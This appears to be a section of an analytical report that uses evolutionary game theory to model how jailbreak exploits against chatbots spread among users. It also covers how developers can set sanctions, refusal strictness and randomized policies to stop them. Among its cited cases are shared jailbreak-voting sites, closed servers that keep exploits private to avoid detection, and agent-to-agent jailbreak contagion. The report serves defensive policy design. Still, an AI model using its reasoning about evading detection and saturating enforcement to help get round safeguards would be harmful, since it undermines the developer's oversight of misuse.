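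A developer could measure growth directly without knowing these values. Suppose an exploit's share is 1 percent in one count and 4 percent four weeks later. The log odds have risen by 1.42, or about 0.35 a week. If nothing changes, the exploit will reach 50 percent about nine weeks after the second count. However, the developer can't work out the payoff gap from the two counts, because a gap of 2 with a time unit of 5.6 weeks fits them as well as a gap of 4 with a time unit of 11.3 weeks. A sanction that lowered the exploit's payoff by 3 would reverse the spread if the gap were 2 but only slow it if the gap were 4.

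More than two counts would also hint at whether people are copying the exploit. If people found it independently at a steady rate, its share would grow fastest at the start, when the most people had yet to find it. With copying, its share grows slowly at first and fastest in the middle.

In practice, some users would probably discover the exploit and others would copy it. Once people copy, even a low rate of discovery is enough for the exploit to spread quickly. Suppose nobody has the exploit at first, and 0.1 percent of the remaining plain users discover it in each time unit. It would take 693 time units to reach half the population without copying, but only 3.8 with copying and a gap of 2.

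### What if users copy whatever seems to work?

Fontanari's derivation doesn't require users to know anybody's average payoff. Each user sees the outcome of only one attempt, so luck makes users switch back and forth more, but its effects cancel out on average. In the example, if sanctions are equally likely whether or not the exploit works, 49 percent of attempts succeed without a sanction and yield 9. A plain user who looks at an exploit user therefore switches with probability 0.49 × 8/52, or about 7.5 percent. An exploit user who looks at a plain user switches back with probability 3.7 percent, and only after a failure or a sanction. The difference is 3.8 percent, which is the gap in average payoff, 2, divided by 52.

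The cancellation depends on people responding in proportion to what they see. Under a cruder rule, which Schlag calls "imitate if better", people copy anyone who did better by any amount. In the same example, 49 percent of plain users who look at an exploit user would switch to the exploit, and 51 percent of exploit users who look at a plain user would switch to plain use. The exploit would slowly die out, even though its average payoff is three times that of plain use. Schlag's explanation is that people who copy this way can't distinguish a lucky payoff from a certain one.

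This habit can also spread an exploit that harms its users. Suppose an exploit works nine times in ten, and one attempt in fifty leads to a sanction that reduces the payoff by 400. With the same value and effort as before, its average payoff is 9 − 1 − 8 = 0, which is worse than plain use. But 88 percent of attempts succeed without a sanction, so 88 percent of plain users who looked at an exploit user would switch. Only 12 percent of exploit users would switch back, so the exploit would displace plain use.

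Rare but severe sanctions may therefore deter fewer people than the product *q*·*L* suggests. A sanction with a loss of only 16 that followed half of all attempts would have the same expected loss of 8. Only 45 percent of attempts would then succeed without a sanction, and the exploit would become less common even among people who copy anyone who did better. Rare bans are also weaker if banned users stop posting, because other users then mostly see the successful attempts.

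It is not clear which habit better describes how people behave. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* fitted several copying rules to the choices of people who played a cooperation game with their neighbours in a network. About 75 percent of choices matched what the most successful neighbour had done in the previous round. But that neighbour had almost always defected (put their own gain before the group's), so anyone who defected for their own reasons would also have looked like an imitator.

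### When only a few people know the exploit

The replicator equation describes averages. Hofbauer and Sigmund point out in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2003) that it assumes either an infinitely large population or that the shares are expected values. That is a good approximation when 0.1 percent of interested users is a thousand people. But an exploit may begin with a single person, who could give it up before anyone else tries it.

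To study such cases, researchers often use a copying rule named after the Fermi function in physics. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, pick two individuals at random and let one adopt the other's strategy. If one of them follows the exploit and the other plain use, the exploit replaces plain use with probability

1/(1 + *e*^(−βΔ)),

and otherwise plain use replaces the exploit. Here Δ is again the difference in average payoffs, and β, the *selection strength*, expresses how much payoffs influence the choice. If β is zero, each encounter is a coin toss. If β is very large, the better strategy practically always wins. In between, people sometimes adopt the worse strategy, as they might if someone exaggerated how well an exploit worked.

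With constant payoffs, the Fermi rule produces the same S-shaped curve in a large population. The log odds rise by tanh(βΔ/2) per comparison, where tanh(x) is close to x when x is small and levels off at 1 as x grows. For a payoff gap of Δ = 2 and β = 1, the log odds rise by 0.76 per comparison, and the exploit goes from 0.1 to 50 percent in about nine comparisons per person. The Fermi rule doesn't produce the replicator equation exactly because, as Fontanari notes, that requires a rule that responds linearly to payoff differences. The paths can differ when there are more than two strategies or when payoffs change.

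In a small population the main question is whether the exploit catches on at all. Its *fixation probability* is the chance that everyone ends up using it, given that *k* people out of *N* use it now. Traulsen and Hauert explain how to calculate this. The number of exploit users goes up or down by one at a time, and under the Fermi rule a step down is always γ = *e*^(−βΔ) times as likely as a step up. It follows that each additional user raises the chance of fixation by γ times as much as the one before. If the first user contributes φ, the second contributes γφ, the third γ²φ and so on, and all *N* contributions must add up to 1, because the exploit has taken over once everybody uses it. Summing the series gives

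fixation probability = (1 − *e*^(−βΔ*k*))/(1 − *e*^(−βΔ*N*)).

When β is zero, every user contributes equally and the probability is just *k*/*N*. For a population of 1,000 and the gap of 2 from the example, the formula gives these figures:

| β | Chance that the exploit wins one encounter | Fixation from 1 user | Fixation from 10 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 2% | 18% |
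| 0.1 | 55% | 18% | 86% |
| 1 | 88% | 86% | almost 100% |

If β is 0.01, an exploit with three times the payoff of plain use still dies out 98 times in 100 when a single person starts it. On average, about 50 people would have to discover it independently before it took over. So if an exploit appears and doesn't spread for months, that is weak evidence that it's unattractive. It may have died out by chance, and it may spread the next time someone finds it, even if the policy hasn't changed.

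Luck matters much less once several people use the exploit. In a large population, the chance that a profitable exploit disappears after *k* people have adopted it is roughly *e*^(−βΔ*k*). With β = 0.1 and a gap of Δ = 2, that chance falls to 5 percent once 15 people use the exploit.

These results depend heavily on β, which nobody has estimated for chatbot users. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) simulate people who decide whether to adopt AI products and copy one another by the Fermi rule. They mostly set β to 1 because that is usual in the literature. But the rule contains only the product βΔ, so a value of β is meaningless without the units of payoff. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) notes that scaling up all payoffs by a constant factor strengthens selection under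 the Fermi rule but doesn't change the course of the replicator equation. A β of 1 therefore implies strong selection if payoffs are in cents and weak selection if the same payoffs are in thousands of dollars.

A poor exploit can also spread by chance. If an exploit's payoff is 1 lower than that of plain use and β = 0.1, a single user has practically no chance of converting everyone else in a population of 1,000, but a 1.6 percent chance in an isolated group of 20. If one member in each of fifty such groups tried the exploit, the odds would be slightly better than even that at least one group adopted it completely. Members of small private servers could therefore settle on methods that do them no good, particularly if they see few results from outside.

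## What if an exploit's payoff depends on how many people use it?

The average payoff of a real exploit probably depends on how many people use it, although this report has so far treated it as constant. Once many people use an exploit, a newcomer can get a tested version with little effort, but the developer also has more chances to notice it. Researchers call a strategy's payoff *frequency-dependent* when it changes with the share of people using that strategy. An exploit may then fail to replace plain use even if its payoff is higher today, and one with a lower payoff today may become attractive if enough people adopt it.

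### Popularity lowers effort but attracts attention

Sharing makes a working exploit easier to find. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, studied archived copies of the 2023 prompt website where users voted. The site ranked exploits by upvotes minus downvotes, so a visitor could just add a request to the most popular one. In the payoff formula, sharing lowers the effort *c* and raises the chance of success *s*.

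Popularity can also raise *q*, the chance of a sanction, under existing rules. (A developer may also patch a popular exploit, but that would change the policy, which is held fixed here.) *Clio* (2024) describes software that Anthropic uses to group similar conversations with its chatbot Claude. The software found a large group of conversations in which many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play. Staff investigated and removed the accounts because they were acting together. Anthropic generally doesn't remove an account for a single violation of this kind, so one person using the same text might well have kept their account.

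Those accounts were automated, but texts that separate people copied from each other would presumably form a similar group. According to the paper, the software is no use for finding rare behaviour, however serious.

Popularity can make sanctions less likely, though, if the developer can only handle a fixed number of cases. In *When Brute Force Fails*, a report on crime control, Kleiman (2005) imagines 1,000 commuters who can pay $10 to park legally or risk a $30 ticket. The only ticket-writer can write 100 tickets a day. If *V* people park illegally, and *V* is at least 100, each faces an expected fine of 3,000/*V* dollars, which is less than the $10 price of parking legally once *V* exceeds 300. The same could happen at an AI company whose staff have to check accounts one by one, but the effect would be weaker if they could remove a whole group of accounts in one decision.

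### Three possible outcomes

Let *g*(*x*) be the exploit's average payoff minus that of plain use when the exploit's share is *x*. In the same time units as before, the share changes at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)*g*(*x*).

Since *x*(1 − *x*) is positive whenever both strategies are in use, the exploit spreads if *g* is positive and declines if *g* is negative. The share stays constant at 0, at 1 and wherever *g* is zero.

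Such a resting point is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance, which happens when *g* is positive just below the point and negative just above it. If the signs are reversed, any disturbance grows. At a share of 0, only the sign just above matters. If *g* is positive there, the exploit can *invade*, or grow from a small start. If *g* is negative there, the first few users will give the exploit up.

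| Sign of *g* as the exploit's share rises | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Always positive | The exploit takes over |
| Always negative | Plain use takes over |
| Positive, then negative | Both strategies coexist at a stable share |
| Negative, then positive | A tipping point separates two stable outcomes |

Traulsen and Hauert give the same classification for two-player games, and add a neutral case in which both strategies always have the same payoff and only chance changes their shares.

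The exploit from the constant-payoff example can illustrate coexistence. It obtained something worth 10, worked half the time and cost 1 in effort, while a sanction cost 50 and plain use yielded 1. The chance of a sanction was 2 percent for everyone. Suppose it now rises by one percentage point for every ten points of share. The expected loss from sanctions becomes 50 × (0.02 + 0.1*x*) = 1 + 5*x*, and

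*g*(*x*) = 2 − 5*x*.

The exploit's net advantage over plain use is positive below a share of 40 percent and negative above it. An exploit that starts out rare therefore spreads until it reaches 40 percent and stays there. At that point the chance of a sanction is 6 percent, which is enough to cancel the exploit's advantage.

For a tipping point, suppose instead that the chance of a sanction stays at 2 percent but sharing improves the exploit. As its share goes from 0 to 1, its success rate rises from 30 to 60 percent and the effort falls from 2 to 1. Then

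*g*(*x*) = 10(0.3 + 0.3*x*) − (2 − *x*) − 1 − 1 = −1 + 4*x*.

The exploit and plain use have equal payoffs when 25 percent of people use the exploit. Below that share, plain use has the higher payoff, so people abandon the exploit, which makes it even less useful to those who remain. Above it, each new user makes the exploit more attractive to the next. A stable state's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting shares that lead to it. Here, every share below 25 percent is in the basin of plain use, and every share above that is in the basin of the exploit.

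In a large population whose members all learn from one another, copying alone can't spread such an exploit from a few users to 25 percent. But a popular website could introduce it to many people at once, or it could spread while enforcement was lax and keep going after enforcement recovered.

Both effects can operate together. Suppose that

*g*(*x*) = −0.5 + 6*x* − 8*x*².

The 6*x* is the benefit of sharing and the 8*x*² is the loss from attention. A squared term is plausible if the developer looks for matching conversations, because the number of matching pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of users. *g* is zero at about 9.5 and 65.5 percent, positive between them and negative elsewhere. So the exploit dies out if it starts below 9.5 percent and otherwise settles near 65.5 percent, even if almost everyone was using it at first.

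*Mate-finding Allee and crowding terms in replicator dynamics* (Kuperman, 2026) finds a similar combination in a Prisoner's Dilemma model where each strategy suffers from its own crowding. A minority of cooperators can persist in this model, but only from some starting points. For games played in larger groups, *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (Peña, 2013) shows that the sign pattern of the gains from switching is most informative when the sign changes no more than twice.

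### Acting before the tipping point

When an exploit has a tipping point, a measure that works early can fail later at the same strength. If *g* = −1 + 4*x*, as before, temporarily doubling the chance of a sanction from 2 to 4 percent lowers *g* by 1 and moves the tipping point from 25 to 50 percent. If the exploit's share is below 50 percent when the increase begins, the share will fall. Once it is under 25 percent, the developer can return the chance of a sanction to 2 percent and the exploit will continue to die out.

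| Share when the campaign begins | Time units until the share falls to 25% |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 |
| 40% | 1.0 |
| 49% | 3.4 |
| 51% | Never |

At 51 percent, the exploit keeps spreading throughout the campaign. The developer would then need heavier sanctions, or a way to make many users stop at once.

Crokidakis (2026), in *The propensity for disobedience*, applies the same equation to rule-breaking in general. In one of the paper's two models, as more people break a rule, breaking it brings less disapproval and obeying it earns less credit. With the paper's illustrative numbers, a population that mostly obeys will keep obeying as long as the chance of punishment is above 6 percent. But once nearly everybody breaks the rule, the chance of punishment has to exceed 24 percent to restore obedience. So if a developer lets enforcement lapse, returning it to its old level may not bring back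 the old behaviour.

On the other hand, a temporary effort can have a permanent effect. In Kleiman's car park, four ticket-writers would raise the expected fine to $12 even if all 1,000 commuters parked illegally. As commuters noticed and began to pay, the risk for the others would rise further. Once fewer than 300 violators were left, one ticket-writer would again be enough. Kleiman suggests that starting with ten ticket-writers might be cheaper than starting with four, since people probably notice near-certain punishment much sooner than a moderate increase in risk.

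### A steady share is not a worsening policy

Suppose a developer counts exploit users every month and always finds that they make up about 40 percent of the interested population. If *g* = 2 − 5*x*, this share is the resting point, where the exploit has no advantage over plain use. The developer may find 40 percent unacceptable, but a steady share isn't a sign that the policy is getting weaker. The number of exploit users can even grow while the share stays the same, if more people come to want what the policy withholds.

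Persuading individual users to stop lowers the share of exploit users only temporarily. If half of them went back to plain use, the share would drop to 20 percent, but it would return to 36 percent within about 1.6 time units. A lasting reduction requires a change in the payoffs. Raising the chance of a sanction by two percentage points at every share would give *g* = 1 − 5*x* and a steady share of 20 percent.

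In a finite population, chance eventually eliminates one of the two strategies. But Traulsen and Hauert note that the average time this takes grows exponentially with population size, so it hardly matters for a widely used chatbot.

When users who exploit a system coexist with users who don't, the developer can usually reduce the exploit gradually. In Crokidakis's other model, where rule-breakers lose more as more people break the rule, a 10 percent chance of punishment leaves half the population breaking the rule, 11 percent leaves a quarter, and 12 percent leaves nobody. Control is less smooth if the exploit also has a tipping point. For *g* = −0.5 + 6*x* − 8*x*², raising the expected penalty by 0.6 lowers the stable share from 65 to 43 percent. Raising it by another 0.03 makes *g* negative everywhere, and the exploit disappears. A developer who stopped at 0.6 would wrongly conclude that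 eliminating the exploit required much heavier sanctions. Once the share was below 9.5 percent, the developer could remove the extra sanctions without the exploit recovering.

### Closed groups can tip on their own

The equation assumes that everyone is equally likely to learn from everyone else. But people learn from those they are in contact with, and an exploit can be common in one group and almost unknown outside it.

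Suppose 10,000 people want what the policy withholds, 500 of them belong to a private server, and 300 of those use the exploit with the 25 percent tipping point. That is 3 percent of the population but 60 percent of the server. If members learn only from each other, the exploit will take over the server, although it would die out in a well-mixed population. The developer will see the overall share rise from 3 to 5 percent and stop there, which looks like coexistence. Small groups also pass a tipping point more easily by chance, since five users are enough to reach 25 percent in a group of 20.

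A closed group can also get the benefits of popularity without most of the attention, because members get advice from one another while the developer looks for patterns across all accounts. In the example with both effects, the sharing term can depend on the share of users within the server, here 60 percent, and the detection term on the share in the whole population, here 3 percent. On the server, *g* is then −0.5 + 6 × 0.6 − 8 × 0.03², or about 3.1. If 60 percent of the whole population used the exploit, *g* would be only about 0.2. So the Discord users who asked members in 2023 not to post exploits publicly had good reason to.

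Whether an exploit spreads beyond such a group depends partly on how many people someone has to see using it before they try it. Network researchers call a behaviour a *complex contagion* if seeing one contact do it isn't enough for someone to take it up. According to *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (2025), risky, costly and novel behaviours are typically complex contagions, and they pass between groups only where many ties connect the groups. Using an exploit that could get people's accounts closed seems to fit that description, in which case a single member who also posts elsewhere would not spread it.

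The evidence is mixed, however. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) notes that field studies have found substantial adoption after contact with a single adopter, even in studies often cited as evidence for complex contagion. *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (2024) compares clustered networks, where a person's contacts also know each other, with random ones, and finds that behaviour spread at least as well on the random networks in most cases. Clustering probably matters most for exploits that are unattractive to a lone user but worthwhile when friends use them too. An exploit that is worthwhile even for its first user doesn't need clustering, and any link to another group may be enough to spread it.

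When users learn in separate groups, the developer can also stop an exploit in some of them with effort that would fail if spread across all of them. In a later post, *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), Kleiman recommends concentrating enforcement on some offenders until they comply, then using the freed capacity on others. Suppose ten servers have 500 members each, 200 of whom use the exploit with the 25 percent tipping point, and the developer can make 400 people return to plain use. If the developer spreads this effort evenly, every server is left at 32 percent and the exploit recovers in all of them. If the developer instead targets 80 people in each of five servers, the share there drops to 24 percent and the exploit dies out. To do this, the developer has to know which accounts learn from one another.

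### What data would tell the cases apart?

In the summer of 2024, Grosse and Ebert surveyed 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least weekly (*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, 2025). About a quarter had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had at first refused. A single survey can't show whether that share was rising, falling or stable.

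Repeated counts are more useful because the log odds of exploit to plain use change at exactly the rate *g*(*x*). In a plot of this rate against the exploit's share, a flat line above zero means that the exploit will take over, a line that falls through zero means coexistence, and a line that rises through zero means a tipping point. Changes in percentage points can hide a decline in the exploit's advantage. If its share goes from 5 to 10 percent in four weeks and later from 30 to 34 percent in four weeks, the log odds grow by 0.75 and then by only 0.18, so the advantage has shrunk by about three quarters.

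The counts also have to continue long enough to show the difference. Starting from one user in a thousand, an exploit with *g* = 2 − 5*x* reaches 4.6 percent of users after two time units, and one with a constant advantage of 2 reaches 5.2 percent. They clearly diverge later, reaching 18 and 29 percent after three units.

Tipping points are harder to observe because populations move away from them. Evidence for one would have to come from comparing many exploits or groups and finding that some peaked at a low share and vanished, while others passed that share and kept spreading. Shen and colleagues report that exploits that didn't spread widely usually vanished soon after they were created. A tipping point would explain this, but so would those exploits not being very good.

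In *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture*, Newberry and Plotkin (2021) developed a method for such comparisons and tried it on baby names. Using records of 245 million Americans, they estimated that names given to about one baby in 10,000 become 1.4 percent more common each year, while names given to more than one in 100 become 1.6 percent less common. The method fits one growth curve to all names together. For exploits this could be misleading, because the best ones are more likely to reach high shares. Among names, for example, biblical ones grow faster than others at every level of popularity, and they make up almost 40 percent of the most common names but only 2 percent of the rarest.

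Newberry and Plotkin also warn that a preference for novelty can look like frequency dependence. Dog breeds go in and out of fashion, so a breed can grow at a given share in one decade and shrink at the same share in another. If only the share mattered, it would do the same both times. Likewise, an exploit that spreads more slowly as it becomes common may be losing users because it is old.

Even a stable share of users doesn't prove that an exploit becomes less rewarding as it grows more popular. Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, use an equation like those for infectious diseases to model how jailbreaks spread between AI agents. Agents talk in pairs, with one asking and the other answering. In each round, a healthy agent that answers an infected one may catch the jailbreak, and infected agents may recover. With an infection probability of 0.8 and a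 recovery probability of 0.2, the infected share levels off at 50 percent, although neither probability depends on that share. The share of people using an exploit could level off in the same way if they pick it up from others and later lose interest.

Data on who adopted an exploit, and in what order, would help show how it spread. *Distinguishing simple and complex contagion processes on networks* (2023) uses people's positions in a network and the order in which they adopt a behaviour to work out whether one contact was enough, several were necessary, or whole groups mattered. Many people could also adopt an exploit without it spreading between them.

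A developer could learn more from an experiment that temporarily raises sanctions in some randomly chosen groups of users who have little contact with the rest. If the two strategies coexist, the exploit's share should return to its old level and stay there once sanctions return to normal. If the exploit's advantage is constant, its share should resume climbing towards 100 percent. If there is a tipping point and the higher sanctions pushed the share below it, the share should keep falling even after sanctions return to normal.

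## Which safety policies are stable, and how should a developer choose among them?

The same exploit can take over under one policy, settle at a steady share under another and die out under a third. To compare policies, a developer needs to know which mixes of exploit use and plain use would last under each, and how to judge a policy that allows more than one lasting mix. Biologists have a standard definition of a lasting mix. Recent work combines this definition with Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a choice and followers respond.

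### What does it take for a strategy to be stable?

John Maynard Smith and George Price defined the *evolutionarily stable strategy*, or ESS, in a 1973 study of animal conflict. It is a strategy that no rare alternative can invade once the population follows it. An ESS can be a mix, such as using an exploit 40 percent of the time.

Write *u*(*y*, *z*) for the average payoff of a user who follows *y* when everyone else follows *z*. In the version given by Ganzfried (2026), in *Evolutionarily Stable Stackelberg Equilibrium*, *x*\* is an ESS if one of these conditions holds for every other strategy *y*:

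- *u*(*x*\*, *x*\*) > *u*(*y*, *x*\*), or
- *u*(*x*\*, *x*\*) = *u*(*y*, *x*\*) and *u*(*x*\*, *y*) > *u*(*y*, *y*).

While *y* is rare, nearly everyone follows *x*\*, so *y* can't spread if it does worse than *x*\* among those people. If the two do equally well among them, then to keep *y* from spreading, *x*\* has to do better than *y* among the few people who use *y*.

A Nash equilibrium requires only that no alternative do better, so it permits ties. Ganzfried gives an example, adapted here to users, of why a tie does not guarantee stability. Plain use always yields 0, while an exploit yields 0 to someone who uses it alone and 1 when everyone else uses it too. Universal plain use is a Nash equilibrium because a lone user gains nothing by switching. But once a few people use the exploit, they do slightly better than everyone else, so plain use is not an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS).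 The only ESS is for everyone to use the exploit.

But an invasion that starts from a tie is very slow. In this example, the exploit's advantage equals its share. Under the replicator equation, it takes about 1,005 time units to grow from one user in a thousand to half the population, compared with 6.9 for an exploit with a constant advantage of 1. It takes only 21 to reach half from 5 percent. A developer could therefore mistake a tie for stability until a popular website introduced the exploit to many people at once.

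The condition about ties also explains why a mixed population can be stable. Take the exploit with an advantage of 2 − 5*x*, which settles at a share of 40 percent. At that share, the exploit and plain use have the same payoff, and so does any mix of the two, which means that every alternative ties. Now suppose the share moves to some other value *y*. Someone who uses the exploit 40 percent of the time then does better than the average user by

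(0.4 − *y*)(2 − 5*y*) = 5(0.4 − *y*)²,

which is always positive. The 40 percent mix is therefore an ESS.

A stable state can be bad for the developer. For example, when an exploit has a tipping point, universal exploit use is evolutionarily stable, and so is universal plain use.

### The invasion test applied to a policy

For plain use to resist an exploit that starts out rare, the exploit has to pay less than plain use:

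*s*·*b* − *c* − *q*·*L* < *a*.

With the numbers used earlier, the left side is 5 − 1 − 1 = 3 and the right side is 1, so the exploit invades. The table gives the change in each term that would prevent this if the others stayed the same.

| Term | Value in the example | Plain use resists if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, *s* | 0.5 | below 0.3 |
| Value of the output, *b* | 10 | below 6 |
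| Effort, *c* | 1 | above 3 |
| Chance of a sanction, *q* | 2% | above 6% |
| Loss from a sanction, *L* | 50 | above 150 |
| Payoff of plain use, *a* | 1 | above 3 |

The developer can also combine smaller changes. With the other terms fixed, the condition becomes *s* < 0.2 + 5*q*, so each percentage point added to the chance of a sanction raises the limit on the exploit's success rate by five points. If the developer detects and sanctions 4 percent of attempts, for instance, the condition holds as long as the exploit succeeds less than 40 percent of the time.

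A policy's stability also depends on the payoff of plain use, which is easy to overlook because it isn't a defence. Suppose an exploit works 25 percent of the time and yields 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 on average. Users do better with plain use as long as the system gives them a partial answer worth 1. If the developer replaces that answer with a flat refusal worth 0, the exploit becomes the better option and spreads, even though its success rate hasn't changed. A stricter policy can therefore be less stable than a lenient one. Wrongly refusing permitted requests also gives users a reason to learn the exploit.

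An ESS has to resist every alternative, but a developer can only test the exploits it knows about. A single undiscovered exploit with a higher payoff makes the policy unstable.

### Choosing a policy that users will adapt to

Making plain use stable can do more harm than good, because strict filters cause false refusals and heavy sanctions sometimes hit innocent users. The developer has to find the policy that serves it best after users have adapted. Biologists and physicians face a similar problem with pests, fish stocks and tumours, which evolve in response to how people treat them.

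The game-theoretic approach to these problems combines leader-follower games with evolutionary games. *Stackelberg Evolutionary Games of Cancer Treatment* traces the leader-follower part to the economist von Stackelberg's work on markets where firms have unequal power. In cancer treatment, the physician leads by choosing a dose, and the cancer cells follow by evolving in response, without reasoning about it. Chatbot users are somewhere between the cells and the firms, since they mostly copy what works but can also think ahead.

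*Stackelberg evolutionary game theory* (Stein, Salvioli and colleagues, 2023) compares managers who differ in how much they anticipate. Some always act as aggressively as they can, for example by giving the highest dose a patient can tolerate. Others anticipate changes in the population's size but not in its traits. The most far-sighted anticipate both and get the best results. Constant aggression is often the worst strategy. In cancer, one reason is that killing drug-sensitive cells leaves more room for resistant ones.

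Blocking one exploit can similarly help another spread faster. In the earlier two-exploit example, B benefited users more than A but started out much rarer, and took 6.9 time units to reach half the population. If the policy had blocked A from the start, B would have needed only 3.8, because it would have competed with plain use instead of with an exploit that was nearly as good. Blocking A still helps until B spreads, but it could do more harm than good overall if B is much more harmful.

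Earlier models of this kind assumed that followers end up with the traits that maximize their fitness. Ganzfried instead requires the followers' response to be an ESS and specifies which one to expect if there are several. The result is an *evolutionarily stable Stackelberg equilibrium*. In the version with finitely many strategies, the developer commits to a policy or a random mix of policies, σ, and users' payoffs are the average over that mix. Let *E*(σ) be the set of ESSs under these payoffs, and *U*(σ, *x*) the developer's payoff when users settle at *x*.

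An optimistic developer assumes that users will settle at whichever ESS is best for the developer, and chooses σ to achieve

max over σ of [max over *x* in *E*(σ) of *U*(σ, *x*)].

A pessimistic developer assumes the worst of the possible ESSs, and chooses σ to achieve

max over σ of [min over *x* in *E*(σ) of *U*(σ, *x*)].

In the pessimistic version, users may end up in the worse state, perhaps because of where they started, even if they don't want to harm the developer.

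In the tie example, suppose the developer gets 1 if everyone sticks to plain use and 0 if everyone uses the exploit. An optimistic developer who accepted any Nash equilibrium would expect 1, while one who insisted on an ESS would expect 0, which is correct if even a few people try the exploit.

Some games have no ESS, and rock-paper-scissors is the standard example. A similar pattern could arise among users of three exploits arranged in a cycle, if the developer's attention to the most popular exploit also exposed users of the next one. Each exploit would rise and fall in turn, and the shares would never settle. With only two strategies, an ESS always exists unless their payoffs are equal at every share. Ganzfried assumes that every policy leads to at least one ESS and that a best policy exists, but doesn't claim that either holds in general. The model for a finite number of strategies also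 assumes that payoffs come from encounters between pairs, so an exploit's advantage has to be a straight-line function of its share. That rules out the curved example that combined sharing with detection.

The paper's only worked application is a published cancer model with three cell types and two drugs. The optimistic version finds a treatment with a calculated quality of life of 0.616, where 1 is a healthy patient, compared with 0.598 for the older method. The improvement arises because the new calculation allows outcomes that the older one excluded, in which one cell type has disappeared and would shrink if it returned, so it isn't evidence that requiring an ESS leads to better decisions.

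### A lenient policy and a strict one

An invented example shows how much the choice between optimism and pessimism matters. Under a lenient policy, an exploit has a payoff of 3 when everyone else uses it and −1 when everyone else sticks to plain use. Plain use always has a payoff of 0. The strict policy lowers both of the exploit's payoffs by 4, which makes both negative. The developer takes some loss from false refusals under the strict policy, but the exploit does no harm.

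| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit's payoff if others use plain use | −1 | −5 |
| Exploit's payoff if others use the exploit | 3 | −1 |
| Developer's payoff if all use plain use | 10 | 6 |
| Developer's payoff if all use the exploit | −20 | 6 |

Universal plain use is an ESS under both policies, but universal exploit use is an ESS only under the lenient one. An optimistic developer chooses the lenient policy and expects a payoff of 10. A pessimistic developer who had to choose one policy outright would choose the strict one, because its payoff of 6 is better than the −20 that the lenient policy could yield.

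A pessimistic developer can do better by mixing policies, applying the strict one to a random fraction *r* of requests. When everyone uses the exploit, the exploit's average payoff is 3 − 4*r*. This is positive if *r* is below 0.75, so universal exploit use remains stable. At exactly 0.75, the exploit and plain use have equal payoffs when everyone uses the exploit. But among plain users the exploit's payoff is −4, so it fails the second condition and isn't an ESS. Plain use is then the only stable outcome, and the developer's payoff is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7. A higher *r* would only add false refusals.

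The pessimistic optimum leaves no margin for error. If *r* is just under 0.75, universal exploit use is still stable, and the developer's worst outcome is about −0.5 instead of 7. The same thing happens if the developer slightly underestimates the exploit's payoff. If the payoff among other exploit users is really 3.2, *r* has to be at least 0.8 to prevent this.

A margin also makes recovery faster. Suppose 99.9 percent of the population already uses the exploit. At *r* = 0.75, half of them would take about 251 time units to return to plain use, because the two strategies have almost equal payoffs at first. At *r* = 0.8, they would take about 20. The extra strictness reduces the developer's payoff from 7 to 6.8, which seems a small loss.

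Whether to be optimistic or pessimistic is partly a factual question, because the outcome depends on how many users start out using the exploit. The lenient policy has a tipping point at 25 percent, so a new exploit with a handful of users will normally die out unless something introduces it to a quarter of the population at once. If the chance of that is *h*, the lenient policy is worth 10 − 30*h* on average, which is more than 7 as long as *h* is below 10 percent.

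As a middle option, the developer can apply the strict policy to a fraction *r* of requests, which raises the tipping point from 0.25 to 0.25 + *r*. With *r* = 0.3, the exploit would need to reach 55 percent of users to take over, and the developer would get 8.8 if plain use held. This is a sensible choice for a developer who is confident that no website or lapse in enforcement could bring the exploit to more than half of the interested users. If the exploit took over anyway, the developer would get −12.2.

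### Should users know which policy will apply?

The 75 percent mix works only if users can't tell which policy will apply to a request, so the developer can publish the probability but has to hide the policy drawn for each request. If users could tell, they might all use the exploit whenever the lenient policy applied and never otherwise. The developer would then get 0.25 × (−20) + 0.75 × 6 = −0.5 on average.

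*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) reaches the opposite conclusion for a decision-maker who must learn a good rule from experience. An opponent chooses which people arrive, one at a time, and each person can disguise themselves in certain ways to get accepted. The decision-maker picks a rule at random for each person. The paper measures *regret*, the number of mistakes beyond those the best single rule would have made.

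If people act before the decision-maker draws the rule, regret can grow in proportion to the number of people. In one construction, the opponent forces a mistake about a quarter of the time, even though some fixed rule would almost never have been wrong. If the decision-maker draws the rule first and reveals it, regret can grow more slowly than the number of people. When the opponent has to fix the order of arrivals in advance, the upper bound on regret per person falls tenfold each time the number of people grows a thousandfold, ignoring constants.

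Revealing the draw helps because people who know the rule respond predictably, which lets the decision-maker learn more from what they do. The algorithm behind the result sometimes accepts everyone, so that nobody has reason to hide their true features. A developer could hardly accept every request for help building a weapon, even occasionally. The decision-maker also finds out after each case whether the decision was right, which a developer seldom does.

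The two results are compatible because the developer in the lenient-strict example already knows all the payoffs, so it has nothing to learn and only needs to make the exploit unattractive on average. Ahmadi and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Braverman and Garg that found something similar for a single feature and a fixed population: a random rule can be more accurate than a definite one, and under the best such rule people gain nothing by manipulating. Ahmadi and colleagues also show that an opponent who selects the people can still cause many mistakes under a random rule. Random strictness is therefore most promising when the developer has good estimates of the payoffs and a fairly stable population of users.

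### Does it help to hide the rule itself?

Companies often keep their decision rules secret to prevent gaming, as Hardt and colleagues note about credit scoring. The best evidence on how much disclosure reduces a model's performance comes from a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built an app that recorded how people used their phones and paid them according to what it inferred. One message offered up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed that the person was a high earner. When the researchers told participants how the rule worked, the performance of standard models dropped by 23 percent on average.

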